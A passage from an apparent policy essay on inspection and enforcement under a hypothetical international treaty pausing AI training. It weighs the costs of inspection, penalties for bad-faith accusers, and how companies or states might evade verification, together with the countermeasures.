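At $3 per chip-hour, stopping all 50,000 chips from hour 36 to day 10 would cost about $31 million. The inspectors could reduce this by letting the site serve customers again as soon as they had checked the wiring. Compensation for the rest should come from the levy on laboratories, because China's mistake was reasonable. The United States had also failed to declare a large data centre, which is itself a smaller breach.

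An accuser should be penalized only for bad faith. The treaty text published by the CTBTO lets its council suspend an abusive accuser's right to request inspections and its right to sit on the council. These suspensions deter abuse better than a bill, since a rich government might be willing to pay $31 million to disrupt a rival's laboratory.

Now suppose the accusation is true. The company's best tactic is to move the work before hour 36. Under the test ban, no state has to accept two inspections at once. An AI treaty should not copy this rule, because the company could send its half-trained model to a second site while inspectors were busy at the first. Chip records would help find that site. Scher and colleagues propose tracing chips through supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, so a company would have to evade several methods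 of detection at once.

Washington could also refuse to admit the inspectors. No voting rule would get them inside, and the run could finish on day 58. But by day 10 the secretariat would have reported publicly that it could not verify compliance, and on about day 16 China could suspend a matching duty. If China responded by resuming its own training, the pause would be close to collapse within three weeks. Under the 65-day procedure, China would have spent two months keeping to limits that the United States was breaking.
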